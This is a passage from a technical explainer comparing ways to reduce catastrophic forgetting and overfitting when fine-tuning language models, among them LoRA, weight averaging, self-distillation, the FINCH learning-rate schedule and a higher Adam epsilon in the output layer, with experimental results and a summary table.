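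*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that full fine-tuning and LoRA caused almost equal forgetting when the model learned almost equal amounts. Across four sets of questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 549 correct answers and lost 703 it had previously got right with full fine-tuning, compared with 551 gained and 705 lost with LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found similar forgetting with both methods. It suggests that LoRA protects a model mainly when the new task is far from what the model already does, as code was for Llama 2. The small difference on maths in Biderman and colleagues' experiments fits that.

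High retention with LoRA may therefore only mean that the model has learned less. Developers can check this by comparing the LoRA model with a fully fine-tuned one stopped at the same target score. LoRA doesn't prevent overfitting either, as the runs in the last section showed. Its dependable advantage is that it needs much less memory.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Developers can also fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and then move it part of the way back. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced this method, known as WiSE-FT, for models like CLIP. The final weights are

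θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁,

where θ₀ is the base model, θ₁ is the fine-tuned one and α is between 0 and 1. It needs no old data and no further training.

A simple case shows why averaging the weights of the base and fine-tuned models can remove much of the forgetting while keeping most of the improvement on the target task. Suppose both losses are quadratic, with the pretraining loss lowest at the base model and the target loss lowest at the fine-tuned one. At a fraction α of the way from the base model to the fine-tuned one, α² of the forgetting remains and (1 − α)² of the improvement is lost. Halfway along, the averaged model therefore has a quarter of the forgetting and three quarters of the improvement.

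*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a CLIP-style model fine-tuned to identify birds. Averaging it equally with the base model raised one of its scores on a separate bird dataset from 71.6 to 82.3, and the corresponding score on the target dataset from 91.1 to 91.5. The experiment used one model, one subject and one random seed.

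In other cases averaging fails. *CFA* (2026) reports that after a small vision-language model learned navigation through reinforcement learning, any move back towards the base model made it worse at navigation. Harmon and colleagues were surprised to find that merging did not reduce forgetting even in a simple case with two models.

Prashant and colleagues report the worst result. Their averaged Qwen model scored 82.5 per cent on the invented authors, but its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 15.7 points, compared with 9.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging can't make forgetting worse in the bowl-shaped case. Here, the weights between the two models may have formed a poor network, or the averaged version may have started from a more aggressively fine-tuned model, since the researchers chose each method's settings by target score alone. Either way, developers should test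 several values of α on both old and new tasks before using one.

Averaging can also undo some effects of training for too long. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged the weights of an early and a later checkpoint, aiming to combine the varied answers of the first with the accuracy of the second. The averaged model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either checkpoint, reaching higher accuracy with less data.

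### Learning from a better-informed copy

On-policy training tends to reduce forgetting, but reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many developers have only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training by using one model in two roles. The teacher sees the question x and an expert's answer c, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer of its own, and training moves its predictions for each token closer to the teacher's. The basic objective is to minimise

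KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c)).

In practice, the researchers got the best results by reversing the KL divergence. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that a 2024 method is also called self-distillation fine-tuning but isn't on-policy.

The method relies on the teacher answering correctly and in roughly the model's usual manner. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task. The model solved 42 per cent of the problems unaided and all of them when it could see an expert's answer. The KL divergence between this teacher and the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary SFT.

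Self-distillation scored higher than SFT on tool use, science and medical questions, without a significant loss of old abilities. When one model learned the three tasks in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with SFT. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. After self-distillation, it answered 89 per cent of direct questions fully correctly and 98 per cent of indirect ones, compared with 80 per cent of each after SFT.

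These comparisons may overstate the advantage, because the researchers tuned each baseline only for the target task, the practice that Joshi and colleagues criticise. In a separate experiment, training on a fixed set of the same teacher's answers improved on ordinary SFT but never matched the full method, which is more direct evidence that the on-policy part helps.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long, since the student has to write new answers throughout training. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the science questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT when Qwen had 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. The method worked poorly for teaching a model a very different way of answering, such as writing out its reasoning for the first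 time. Students also picked up phrases like "Based on the text" that made sense only for the teacher.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives this idea some theoretical support. It proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that SFT drives the probability of old correct solutions towards zero when they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation preserves the ability to produce correct ones.

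A related method, SDPO, can forget a lot when trained on a longer sequence of tasks. Its teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message, instead of an expert's answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reports that it balances learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues then trained models on maths, science, tool use and code in turn. With a fixed teacher, SDPO scored 56.4 per cent on maths after the first stage, against 44.7 for GRPO. By the end, SDPO had fallen to 34.4 on maths and 9.9 on tool use, whereas GRPO finished above the base model in every category.

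SDPO did even worse when the teacher was updated quickly from the student, with scores close to zero after the third stage. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which the student's flaws pass into the teacher and return as training targets. Shenfeld and colleagues' method also updates its teacher from the student, so it could develop the same loop, though it didn't over their three tasks.

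Self-distillation should make overfitting less likely because the student keeps generating new answers, so it has less fixed text to memorise. But the prompts and expert answers still repeat.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

Prashant and colleagues tested those baselines in order to evaluate FINCH, a method that changes only the learning rate. They prove, under standard assumptions, that the rise in old-task loss from one training step is at most

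C₁·η·√L + C₂·η²·L,

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The size of the gradient is at most proportional to √L, so a batch that the model predicts badly can move the weights a long way. FINCH keeps the main term constant by setting

η = κ/√L,

with a cap on the rate and a running average of the loss in place of L. When the loss is 4, the rate is κ/2. When it has fallen to 0.25, the rate is 2κ, four times as high.

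| | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: change in old abilities | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: change in old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the invented authors and the average change, in points, on the four general benchmarks. Averaged across these facts, the chemistry questions and the instructions in Galician, FINCH reduced forgetting by 93 per cent. A uniformly low learning rate preserved old abilities about as well but taught the model far fewer of the facts, so the timing of the small steps mattered as well as their size.

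The proof gives only an upper bound on forgetting, and Prashant and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight or the schedule optimal. As with self-distillation, the ordinary runs used settings chosen for the target task alone, so part of the 93 per cent may reflect avoidable forgetting in the baseline.

FINCH could also make overfitting worse, because it takes its largest steps when the training loss is lowest, which is when a model has nearly memorised its examples. The held-out scores in the table show no sign of harm, but a developer who trains for many epochs should watch the held-out loss or set a lower cap.

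### Words the new data never use

Han and colleagues froze different groups of weights during training in their Korean experiments to see which ones caused the forgetting, and traced much of it to the output layer. This layer has a list of weights for each token in the model's vocabulary, called the token's output embedding, and uses it to score that token as the next word. Korean text contains few of the tokens common in English or code. In five stable settings, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients, which mostly belong to rare tokens, prevented 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting without harming the learning of Korean. Freezing weights with similarly small gradients in the body of the network made almost no difference.

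Every training step lowers the scores of the tokens that weren't the right answer. If the model gives one of these tokens probability p when its internal state is h, the gradient for that token's embedding is p·h. For a token that never appears in the new data, the gradient is tiny but keeps pushing the score down. Adam, the algorithm described in the section on failed training runs, divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, so a tiny gradient in a constant direction produces a full-sized step.

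The tiny constant in Adam's formula, ε, shrinks each step by the factor

√v / (√v + ε),

where √v is the typical gradient size. The usual ε is 0.00000001, too small to matter for most weights. Han and colleagues raised it to 0.0001 for the output layer only. An output weight with √v of 0.00000005 then moves at about 0.05 per cent of full speed, while weights that training uses more heavily still learn.

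This setting removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven stable setups, with models of up to 12 billion weights from four families. With one exception, the models learned Korean about as well as they did without it, or better. In two of six runs of a 410-million-weight model, each with a different seed, the setting helped little and the model learned less. The setting also worked well with replay. In one Qwen experiment, 1 per cent replay alone removed 28 per cent of the forgetting, the setting alone removed 70 per cent, and both together removed 80 per cent.

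The finding helps explain LoRA's mixed results. Developers using LoRA usually freeze the output layer. When Han and colleagues trained it at LoRA's high learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold, and raising ε removed 91 per cent of that. Some of the protection against forgetting that people attribute to low rank may therefore come from the frozen output layer.

The push on absent tokens resembles the bias that Mai and colleagues found against classes left out of fine-tuning. They largely corrected that bias afterwards with one constant, but a similar repair failed here, where removing the shared drift from the embeddings after training reversed less than 5 per cent of the forgetting. Han and colleagues found that the other changes to the embeddings had partly compensated for the drift, so removing the drift alone left those changes with nothing to offset.

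The remedy works mainly when the new data uses unfamiliar vocabulary. When the researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary English instructions, it removed only 6 to 15 per cent of the forgetting, because most of the forgetting came from other parts of the network. Developers can estimate in advance whether it is worth trying by counting how many tokens common in the old text are rare in the new data. The remedy doesn't apply to training algorithms that, unlike Adam, don't scale the update to each weight separately.

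### Choosing a method

The entries on overfitting are less certain than those on forgetting, because most of these experiments didn't measure the two separately.

| Method | What it needs | Effect on forgetting | Effect on overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old data or a close substitute, and extra steps | Often a large reduction | Can lower held-out loss, but the model may overfit a small store |
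| Elastic weight consolidation | Old data to estimate the Fisher weights | Reduces it, at some cost to learning if the tasks conflict | Should reduce it |
| KL penalty | The base model and suitable prompts | From a slight reduction to near-elimination, depending on the prompts | Should reduce it |
| LoRA | Less memory than full fine-tuning | From a large reduction to none at equal learning | Does not prevent it |
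| Weight averaging | The base weights and tests of several mixes | From substantial recovery to further loss | Can restore variety in answers |
| Self-distillation | A model that learns well from examples in its prompt, and about four times the training time | Large reduction over a few tasks; a related method collapsed over a longer sequence | Probably reduces it |
| FINCH | A learning rate tied to the training loss | 93% less on average in its first tests | Could increase it in long runs |
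| Higher ε in the output layer | Adam or a similar algorithm | 39 to 68% less with unfamiliar vocabulary, much less otherwise | Unknown |
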